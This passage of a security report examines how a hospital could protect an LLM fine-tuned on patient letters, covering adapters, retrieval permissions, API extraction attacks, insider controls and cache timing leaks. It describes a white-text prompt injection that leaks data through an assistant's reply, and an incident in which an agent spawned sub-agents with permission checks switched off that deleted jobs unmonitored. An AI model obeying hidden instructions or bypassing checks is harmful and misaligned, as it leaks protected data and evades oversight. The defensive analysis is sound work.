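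Pooled training works best but takes the most computing time. Ten wards have 1,023 possible combinations, each with its own adapter, and each letter is used to train 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations. A hospital with one restricted ward needs only two adapters, one trained on the general letters for all staff and one trained on all the letters for the ward's 40 staff.

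An adapter can't reveal records it wasn't trained on, so the remaining risk is that the software loads the wrong adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues designed an audit for this, in which the auditor logs in as a member of one group and checks whether a membership test can separate that group's training records from another group's. When each user belonged to one group, the simplest test, which uses only the loss, reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on four datasets with Llama. It reached 0.81 on a set of medical questions that the researchers had split into artificial groups with similar content.

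High scores are good for the audit, but they also mean that each adapter has memorised a lot about its own group's records. Anyone in the group who can see the model's probabilities could run the same test on a patient. An adapter trained with differential privacy would presumably score worse on the audit but protect patients better.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to dividing weights by permission on the grounds that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability without making the model worse. This is a good argument against splitting up a model that has already trained on everything. Adapters avoid the problem by leaving a public base model unchanged, but each one has to learn the hospital's house style from scratch.

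### A role label in the prompt

A simpler approach is to train one model on everything and have the software add the user's role to each question. The training examples teach the model to answer some roles and refuse others. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues tested this in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), using invented organisations with 20 roles each and 6,000 training examples per dataset.

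Models that wrote their own answers or refusals wrongly complied when employees asked for material outside their role's permissions in 24–34% of cases on questions from an existing dataset and 30–50% on synthetic company data. Models trained only to grant or deny access were not reliably better, with error rates from 18% to 77%. The same models refused nearly every request from roles that did not exist in the organisation, so most errors involved employees with real roles, whose access an organisation such as a hospital needs to keep separate.

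Users can also lie about who they are. Almheiri and colleagues tested requests containing phrases such as a claim to be the chief executive, and one model handled 70% of them correctly. Training on similar tricks raised that to 87%. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) replaces the visible label with subtle, user-dependent changes to the query, which should be harder to forge. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares prompting, a separate verification step and adapter training, and finds that wrongly granted access and needless refusals persist.

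Error rates like these are far too high for psychiatric letters. A role label also doesn't protect against theft of the weights, since the thief can type any role. With separate adapters, someone who copies the general adapter gets none of the psychiatric ward's letters.

### Retrieval that checks permission

The hospital could also keep the letters out of the weights and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A doctor who asks for a draft letter for a patient gets one based on that patient's earlier letters, if the doctor may open them. The database can apply the same permissions as the records system to each letter.

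The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which moving the permission check into the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so the test alone is weak evidence. The better argument for checking permissions in the database is that a database rule runs the same way every time, whereas a model that infers permissions from a passage's content will sometimes be wrong.

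The system has to check that a user may see a passage before adding it to the prompt. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks on nine open models and 25 production GPTs that all extracted text within two queries. Leakage may get worse as models improve. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on fourteen models and found that those better at following instructions leaked more. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends checking permission again after the search, just before the text reaches the model.

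Even then, checking only the permissions of the person who asks may not prevent a leak. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message, for instance in white text. It tells Alice's assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Revenue is $7 million, so the draft reply suggests 7 May, and Alice sees nothing wrong with it. Alice was allowed to see the figure, so checking her permissions would not have stopped the leak. The paper proposes retrieving only what every recipient may read, or asking Alice for consent. A hospital assistant that drafts replies to outside clinics would need the same rule.

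According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), protections of this kind commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. Fleshman and colleagues note that retrieval also depends on the search finding the right documents, and that a prompt holds a limited amount of text, whereas their adapters were trained on an average of more than 50 million tokens each. The search index is also another copy of the letters to protect.

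Retrieval still seems the best way for the hospital to supply facts about a patient, because those facts matter only when a doctor is writing about that patient. Fine-tuning is more useful for house style. The hospital can remove the identifiers from letters that all the model's users may read, then train the model on them.

### When someone loses permission

A nurse who leaves the psychiatric ward should lose access to its letters that day. With retrieval, the database applies the new permission to her next query. With separate adapters, an administrator changes one entry in the list that links people to adapters. With a role label, the login system can give her a different role, but this blocks her access only if the model reliably refuses her requests for the letters.

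Changing what a role may see is harder. Almheiri and colleagues' method cannot change or add roles after training, so the hospital would have to retrain the model. Under the audience rule, a doctor who loses access to a single letter in the training set must also lose access to the model, unless the hospital retrains it without that letter. Bhatt and colleagues leave open how to handle permissions that change and access lists that were wrong from the start.

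If the hospital has to withdraw a letter altogether, it can delete it from a retrieval database in moments. With separate adapters, it has to retrain only those that used the letter. In Fleshman and colleagues' experiments, this took as little as one-eightieth of the compute needed to train on the whole dataset again, and Llama 2's perplexity on the removed pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9. The saving is smaller with pooled training because one letter may affect many adapters. A single model with role labels has to be retrained in full.

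### What token probabilities give away

People who pass all these checks can learn more from some APIs than from others. A chat page returns only the text, but many APIs can also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. Developers use these to judge how confident a model is, and an attacker can do the same. If the model completes a patient's phone number with a probability of about 0.9 for each digit, the number probably came from a letter, whereas a probability of about 0.1 for each digit means the number is a guess.

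Probabilities for text that the user supplies are even more revealing, because someone could paste in a letter and test directly whether the model was trained on it. OpenAI's API returned these probabilities if the user combined two settings, until the company removed that combination in 2023.

Some APIs also let users apply a logit bias. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the bias is a number that the user adds to the scores of chosen tokens. It has legitimate uses, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format, but it also exposes tokens that would not normally appear in the top five. If a user adds B to token i's score, and the API then reports log-probabilities yᵢ for that token and y_R for a reference token R, the original scores differ by

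zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Suppose B is 50 and the API reports −1 for token i and −45 for R. The reported values differ by 44, and subtracting B gives −6, so token i was originally about 400 times less likely than R. An attacker could score every possible next digit of a hospital number this way.

### How an API revealed a model's final layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to recover the weights of the final layer of several OpenAI models through the ordinary API. That layer is a table W that turns a list of h internal numbers into a logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In one early Llama model, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

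Each list of 32,000 logits is W multiplied by only h numbers, so the lists can vary in at most h independent ways. After about 4,096 different prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The researchers collected more than h lists and used singular value decomposition to count how many were independent, and so find h. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix, which recovers the layer up to a change of coordinates.

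"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that reconstructs full lists of logits from the top five log-probabilities and the logit bias, since no known production API returned the full lists. The attack recovered the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. It also found the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper estimates that extracting the final layer of one version of that model would cost under $2,000, but this was not done.

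OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed is to forbid requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it, because an attacker with only the logit bias can keep adjusting it and watch which token comes out on top. The researchers' best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit.

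The attack recovers one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. A thief would gain almost nothing by using it on the hospital's model, because the base model is public and the adapter would normally leave the final layer unchanged. The hospital's reason for switching off log-probabilities and logit bias is that they reveal information about patients.

### Copying a model's behaviour

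An attacker can copy much of what a model does without recovering any weights. In distillation, they send the model many prompts, collect the answers and train another model to reproduce them. Developers routinely use this method to make smaller versions of their own models. Token probabilities make distillation more efficient because they show how likely the alternatives were, but text alone is enough.

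In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that treats unauthorised distillation as a security threat. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The companies allegedly spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and proxy services known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

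The agencies recommend watching for unusual usage, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and sharing information between providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of distilling the model. A hospital can't do that, since a false alarm would put errors into a patient's letter.

Distillation matters less to the hospital than to these companies because most of its model's ability comes from a base model that anyone can download for free. But a copy trained on the hospital model's answers would learn any patient details in them, and the hospital would have no control over that copy.

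### Which limits address which threats

The limits on an API work against different attacks, and none of them affects someone who has copied the weights.

| Limit | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No token probabilities | Membership tests based on the loss; telling real numbers from invented ones | Strongly memorised details; membership tests that need only text |
| No logit bias | Recovering hidden scores and the final layer | Attacks that use ordinary answers |
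| Rate limits | Distillation; repeated sampling; testing thousands of names | A single well-chosen prompt |
| Identity checks and personal accounts | Use by outsiders; evading rate limits with extra accounts | Misuse by authorised staff |

Rate limits work very well against attacks that need many queries. Extracting ada's final layer took up to 20 million queries, which would take one person more than 270 years at 200 a day. Repeating a prompt 10,000 times to find a weakly memorised number would take 50 days at the same rate, or one day for someone with 50 accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn about this use of multiple accounts, which is a serious problem for a public API. A hospital can tie each account to a member of staff on its payroll. But a nurse who has one of a patient's letters and wants a phone number that the model has strongly memorised may need only one request.

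## Limiting staff access to weights and training data

Limits on the API don't stop an engineer who can open the hospital's adapter file directly. For that, the hospital needs rules about who may access the file, for how long and from which machine. AI companies have published the most detailed descriptions of such rules, and some of those companies have had trouble with insiders.

### What insiders have taken

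In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral had built it by further training Meta's Llama 2 and had given copies to selected customers. RAND cites this leak and the 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model as evidence that leading models have already leaked irreversibly.

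The Mistral case is the closest known parallel to the hospital's, because the leaked file was a 70-billion-parameter model that Mistral had trained from downloadable weights. The leaker did not work for Mistral, which had no say in that person's hiring, laptop or permissions. If the hospital gave a partner clinic a copy of its model, it would likewise depend on the clinic's staff not to leak it.

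From 2022 to 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents described the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection.

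In a third case, in 2026, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside companies employed and vetted the contractors. The key let them use models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

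In the most recent case, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found the device plugged into the back of a television about two days after someone installed it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still before the courts.

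Researchers quoted in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) conclude that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. But prosecutors say the engineer in the case was not authorized to enter the room. If so, OpenAI had the correct rule but did not enforce it at the door.

Four cases can't show how often insiders steal weights. Companies have little reason to publicise thefts, and may never notice one if the thief keeps the copy private. But they do show that insiders cause harm in different ways. Ding and Mistral's leaker misused access they legitimately had, so giving fewer people access would have helped. The contractors went beyond their permissions, and stopping them required fixing the software flaw.

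### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, from using stolen passwords to bribing staff. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public. The report also defines five security levels, each based on which attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

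| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and two specialised in insider threats. RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker can do are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The levels are useful as a common vocabulary, but they don't measure the probability of theft.

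RAND's main advice on staff access is to keep fewer copies of the weights, authorise fewer people to access them, and let everyone else use the model through interfaces that do not reveal the weights.

Every copy needs its own access list and monitoring, and training produces many copies. If the hospital's training program saved the adapter once an hour during a run as long as Erlangen's, it would leave 58 files. The hospital can delete all but the last file when training succeeds. It can also keep that file in one store and have the serving machines load it from there instead of keeping their own copies on disk.

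The advice about interfaces makes sense because most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. A doctor needs a draft letter, a tester needs the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and an auditor needs probabilities for chosen records. A server can provide all of these without offering a command to export the weights.

Such an interface protects the weights only from people who can't change the server's software. An engineer who writes that software could add an export command. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some code changes, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and named teams responsible for critical parts of the code (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The hospital could require a second engineer to approve any change to the programs that read the adapter.

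### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access, regardless of their skill or motives. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it applies to its more capable models, aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that target the company with new methods of attack. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats this exclusion and explains that stopping these attackers would take more investment in security than the company has yet made.

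The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to an insider's access to the weights rather than their skill. An engineer who can request an hour's access to the hospital's adapter counts as a sophisticated insider, even if she only leaves a copy on a train. A skilled spy in the hospital's finance office counts as a basic insider until he gains access to the weights. The person who leaked Mistral's model had a copy of it, so they also count as sophisticated.

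The exclusion therefore covers the people who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic's controls can still affect them, since some apply only to employees who request access, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the controls would be enough. The hospital would be in much the same position with its own engineers, who are among the people it most needs to guard against.

### How a request for access works

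Suppose an engineer at the hospital wants to open the adapter file to learn why the model keeps misspelling a drug's name. Under controls like Anthropic's, she would have to log in from a laptop that the hospital manages and has approved for this purpose. She would confirm her identity with a physical security key, which an attacker can't steal through a fake login page, and write down why she needs access. A second person would then have to approve the request, and the permission would expire automatically after a set time.

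Several limits would still apply while she worked. Anthropic's privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, so a thief who hijacks a session loses it within the hour. Storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights outside the company's security perimeter. Network rules reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even when the login details are valid. The company also blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices and collects logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual behaviour.

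Anthropic also uses honeypots, decoys that honest staff have no reason to touch. The hospital could put a file called "psychiatry_adapter_final" in a folder near the real one and raise an alarm whenever anyone opened it. This would take little work to set up, and it could catch a curious employee as well as a thief.

Approval by a second person, which Anthropic calls two-party control, does the most to constrain people who are entitled to request access. A single stolen account is no longer enough to open the weights, and an employee who wants to copy them has to give a colleague a reason for opening them. But the colleague approves only the reason and may not see what happens next, so an engineer with a real bug to fix can copy the file in the same session. In a team of three, people can also start approving each other's requests out of habit. The hospital could have someone outside the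 engineering team give the second approval, such as the person responsible for patient records, though that person may not know whether a technical reason makes sense.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly Anthropic applies these rules. In 2025 the company said it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. Its February 2026 report omits some details of two-party control for public safety reasons. Its August report lists the same ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them without saying which, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Keeping weak points secret is reasonable, but the published list describes Anthropic's intentions better than it describes the restrictions an insider would face in practice.

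A company's internal controls also don't protect copies held elsewhere, as Mistral found. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent safeguards, including access approval, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. A hospital can write similar terms into a contract with a partner clinic, but it has much less bargaining power over a large cloud company and also needs technical barriers against that company's staff.

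### Removing standing access

Standing access is convenient for engineers, but it also lets anyone who steals an engineer's password use that access at any time. If ten engineers at the hospital have standing access to the adapter, their accounts can open it for a total of 1,680 hours a week. If each of them instead requests two one-hour sessions a week, the total falls to 20 hours. A thief with a stolen password would then have to use it during one of those sessions or persuade a second person to approve a new one.

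Shorter access protects the hospital much less against an engineer who plans to copy the file, because she needs only one approved session. It does leave fewer people to investigate if the adapter appears online, because investigators can check who opened it and when. With standing access, any of the ten engineers could have read it at any time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026 and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. The company does not say by how much. For the wider effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new features.

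The reduction covered automated accounts as well as human ones. The hospital would have several automated accounts, such as those that run training, load the adapter onto the server and make backups. Two-party control suits them badly because a nightly backup can't wait for approval. The hospital can instead restrict each account to one task, one set of files and one machine. For example, if the hospital encrypts the adapter first, the backup program can copy it without the key.

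AI agents complicate limits on staff access because they can act with an employee's permissions and start other agents. In an incident described by ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, and the company found out only because of the deletion. If an agent had only copied a file, the company might not have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

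### What a bandwidth limit protects

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps weights, a control it described in 2025 as experimental. Large models take a long time to copy over a slow connection, which gives security staff time to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limit low enough that even an attacker who had broken into most of its systems would find it very hard to copy a model undetected. Setting up the limit also required the company to work out where its data was going.

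The company has not published its limit. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight would take

140,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours.

A transfer that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at 9 a.m. on Sunday, so the hospital would need automatic alerts or someone on duty over the weekend to benefit from the delay.

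An adapter is far smaller. Consider a rank-16 adapter on the query and value tables of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. The query table turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192, and the value table turns 8,192 into 1,024. In each layer, the adapter has

- 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights for the query table
- 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 weights for the value table

Each layer has 409,600 weights, so 80 layers have about 32.8 million. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 66 megabytes and takes about a minute to copy.

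| File | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| A secret model of 2 terabytes | 2,000 GB | 23 days |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 16 bits | 140 GB | 39 hours |
| The same model, compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB | 10 hours |
| Rank-16 adapter on all linear layers | 400 MB | 7 minutes |
| Rank-16 adapter on query and value tables | 66 MB | 1 minute |

The third row matters because a thief who can run programs on the machine can compress the weights before sending them. The person who leaked Mistral's model posted a compressed version, which was still good enough to attract attention.

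Requiring staff to log in every hour makes the limit more effective for large files. Someone who hijacked a session could transfer 3.6 gigabytes in an hour, which is less than 3% of the full 70-billion-parameter model but enough for about 55 copies of the smaller adapter.

A stricter limit wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make the model too slow on a busy morning. To make copying the small adapter take 39 hours, the hospital would have to cut the limit to about 470 bytes per second. A 500-word letter takes up about 3,000 bytes, so the model could send out only one letter every six seconds for the whole hospital.

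Merging the adapter into the base model doesn't protect the adapter from an insider who can run programs where the 140-gigabyte merged file is stored. The insider can subtract the public weights there and use a standard method to factor the difference into two small matrices, together about the size of the original adapter. Full fine-tuning would make the difference harder to compress, but fully fine-tuned models usually memorise more of their training data.

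RAND assumes that weights are large when it reasons about protecting them. It notes that a model's architecture is harder to protect because it is much smaller and can leave over a network or in an engineer's head. An adapter of 33 million numbers is too large to memorise, but it is closer in size to a folder of documents than to a frontier model.

A bandwidth limit therefore protects a large secret base model well. But the hospital's base model is already public, and the limit does little to protect the adapter, which holds whatever the model has memorised about patients.

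Blocking outbound traffic by default should help the hospital more, because it works for files of any size. Anthropic now does this on its computing clusters. The hospital's model server only needs to answer requests from the internal web page and send logs to one other machine, so the hospital can block every other connection. An engineer could still hide pieces of the adapter in the model's answers or in the logs, but that takes more skill than uploading a file to a personal account. The block also doesn't stop someone from copying the adapter to a memory stick, so the machines that hold the adapter should not accept memory sticks.

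### The training letters

The file of training letters needs at least as much protection as the adapter because it contains the patients' letters in full, so a thief wouldn't have to extract them from the adapter. It is also small. If each of the 14,479 letters at Erlangen took up 4 kilobytes, the whole set would be 58 megabytes, which an insider could copy in under a minute at 1 megabyte per second.

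Few people need to read the training data. If it consists of letters, for example, the training program can read them through its own account while engineers watch the loss and test the model on invented cases. Someone has to check that the software has removed names correctly, but that person can review a sample of a few hundred in a session that expires. If training fails because one letter is badly formatted, an engineer can ask to see only that letter.

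The hospital can also delete the file after training, since the originals remain in the archive. It should keep a list of the letters it used so that it can rebuild the file for a later training run or tell a patient whether their records went into the model. The list is sensitive if all the letters came from one clinic, but it reveals much less than the letters do.

An engineer who can't open the letters may still be able to write training code that does. A single line that prints each letter to a log would expose the whole set to anyone who can read the log. The second engineer who reviews changes to the training code should look for this, and the hospital can store training logs under the same restrictions as the letters.

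### How secure the leading companies are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither fully meets level 3, which is well below what it takes to stop a state such as China.

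Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, because outside assessors can't see which controls have exceptions or how well the monitoring works. A full inspection could raise or lower the rating.

However, Anthropic's reports support the general conclusion. They exclude attacks by states using new methods, which a company would have to resist to reach the higher levels. They also exclude employees who can request access to weights. RAND's third level includes insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal seems to fall short of that level in this respect, even if every control works as described. In its August report, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, according to ai.rud.is.

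Better protection would slow AI companies down, partly because researchers who have to request access for every experiment will run fewer of them. Rosen's recommendations include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach, and she accepts that such measures could delay new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the law should require it.

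*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are investing in defence, for instance by hiring from US intelligence agencies. But Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing sites run by providers with uneven security, and attackers have better AI tools. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as companies close off other ways to misuse or copy a model, such as distillation.

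Insider controls are still useful to the hospital, even though Anthropic itself can't stop every insider. Few foreign states would spend millions of dollars to steal a model whose base is free to download. The hospital is more likely to face a curious employee, a careless engineer or a criminal with a stolen password, and limiting access works better against them. But the hospital has fewer people than Anthropic to run the controls. In May 2025 about 5% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. A hospital with 2,000 staff would need about 100 people to match that share.

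### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

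Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, and this list must include insiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights include limiting access, reviewing it regularly, and running background checks on people who could obtain the weights.

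Neither text is aimed at a hospital that trains an adapter on a public model. In the EU, the hospital's main duties come from data-protection law, which requires it to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. That requirement covers the training letters and, if the EDPB's view prevails, probably the adapter too. The hospital normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to describe what happened and, where possible, how many people are affected, which will be difficult if it has no record of who opened the adapter.

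## Leaks between customers through shared caches and batches

Controls on staff access protect files but not the prompts that doctors type. Serving software saves money by reusing computation across users, which can let one user work out what another typed. The attacker may need only an ordinary login and a way to time the replies.

### Why serving software shares work

To produce one token, the GPUs have to read all of a model's weights from memory, which is 140 gigabytes for the hospital's model. Once a GPU has read a weight, it can apply that weight to many requests almost as quickly as to one. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang therefore run requests in batches and add a new request whenever an old one finishes.

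Customers with different fine-tuned models can share a batch if their models are adapters on the same base. The software multiplies the whole batch by the common weights, then adds the effect of each customer's adapter. Ten 70-billion-parameter models with their adapters merged in would take up 1,400 gigabytes of GPU memory, whereas one base model with ten separate 400-megabyte adapters takes up 144 gigabytes.

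Prefix caching saves work on prompts that begin with the same text. The software keeps the KV cache from earlier requests, and when a new prompt starts with the same tokens, it reuses those results and processes only the rest. The match has to begin at the first token because each token's entry depends on every token before it. Matches are common because many applications put the same instructions in front of every question. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports reuse rates between users of 9% to 63% in three sets of chats and prompts.

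Two users can correctly share cache entries only if they use the same weights, because an adapter changes the intermediate results that the cache stores. If a hospital serves its own adapter on rented GPUs, the only people sharing that cache are its own staff. Leaks to outside users become a concern if the hospital also sends text to a public model through a commercial API, for example to summarise letters. Leaks among staff matter too, because a receptionist should not be able to find out what a psychiatrist has asked about a patient.

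### Testing guesses by timing the first token

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its answer. If the opening of the prompt is already in the cache, the first token comes sooner. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the time for each uncached token as

2 × number of weights / operations per second

A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations to process a token. An NVIDIA A100 GPU can perform 312 trillion per second, so this takes about 0.45 milliseconds. Loading a cached token's entry takes about 0.0002 milliseconds, and the difference adds up over a long prompt. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on a prompt with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

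Suppose the hospital's web page puts every request for a referral letter into the same template. The template starts with "Write a referral letter for", followed by the patient's name and diagnosis, then 300 tokens of fixed style instructions, and then the doctor's notes. A receptionist knows the template and the patient's name, and wants to know which of 100 possible diagnoses the patient has.

1. The doctor requests a letter, and the software caches the prompt.
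2. Soon afterwards, the receptionist sends the template with the same name and the first diagnosis on her list, and times the first token.
3. She does the same for the other 99 diagnoses.

A wrong guess matches the cached prompt only up to the diagnosis. A correct guess also matches the 300 tokens of instructions that follow, so the first token of the response should arrive about 135 milliseconds sooner. An attacker who did not know the patient's name would have to try every diagnosis with every likely patient.

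She gets only one clean measurement per diagnosis, because her guess is then cached and repeating it will get a fast response. With a single measurement, Song and colleagues' test caught 88% of matches and wrongly flagged 10% of non-matches. At those rates, she would get about ten false alarms among the 99 wrong diagnoses, and a shortlist of about 11. Combining ten measurements improved the rates to 99% and 0.3%, which would leave 0.3 false alarms on average. However, their test had to detect a difference of just one token, and a difference of 300 tokens should be much easier to detect.

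Moving the fixed instructions to the start of the template would remove most of this signal. A correct guess would then match only the few extra tokens of the diagnosis, saving perhaps one or two milliseconds.

Some software also matches text only in blocks. Recent versions of vLLM use blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a guess produces no match unless all 16 tokens are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks, far too many to try. But Addagada points out that this protection fails for templates, because the attacker already knows the rest of the block. The attacker still has only 100 diagnoses to try, and can check whether a doctor has just asked about a particular one with a single request.

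### What attackers recovered in the laboratory

Song and colleagues tried to recover whole prompts without a template. They ran SGLang with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a local network and targeted the hidden instructions that an application puts before each user's question. A smaller model, fine-tuned on similar instructions, guessed each next token, and the attack used response times to check the guess. The researchers report a success rate of 89% and an average of 111 queries per recovered token.

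Even in the more successful half of the 200 target prompts, they recovered only about 12 tokens on average, so the 89% success rate isn't the share of text recovered. They stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any position, and their longest recovery was 81 tokens. They could also make the application reload its instructions into the cache before each measurement, which an attacker can't do with a prompt that a doctor sends once.

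*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their exact timing. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those with the longest match in the cache. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests, then several guesses, then more dummies. A correct guess moves up the queue and comes back between the two groups of dummies, while wrong guesses come back last.

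On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, PromptPeek recovered at least part of the prompt in 95% of cases when the attacker had no prior knowledge, and at least part of the user's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template. With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered 56 of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace in full, 102 in part and 22 not at all. When the attacker knew the templates, it recovered the user's input in full for 170 of the 180.

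In one case, the attacker knew the template for a diet and exercise plan and needed only 60 guesses to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height. That count excludes dummy requests, and each round needed more than 32 of them on this server. A hospital could notice that much traffic from one account.

Some systems also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is similar in meaning to an earlier one. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could detect that someone had asked about a named person with a particular medical condition. One probe detected 81.4% of such requests. Five probes detected 95.4% but also wrongly flagged 15.2% of requests about the same person with a different condition, so the attack would work poorly for choosing among 100 diagnoses. A semantic cache could also return a letter written for a different patient with a similar history,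 which is a simpler reason for the hospital to avoid using one.

### An audit of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services for the timing difference in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent one with the same first 95% but a different ending. The researchers compared the response times for the second account's prompts with those for entirely new prompts.

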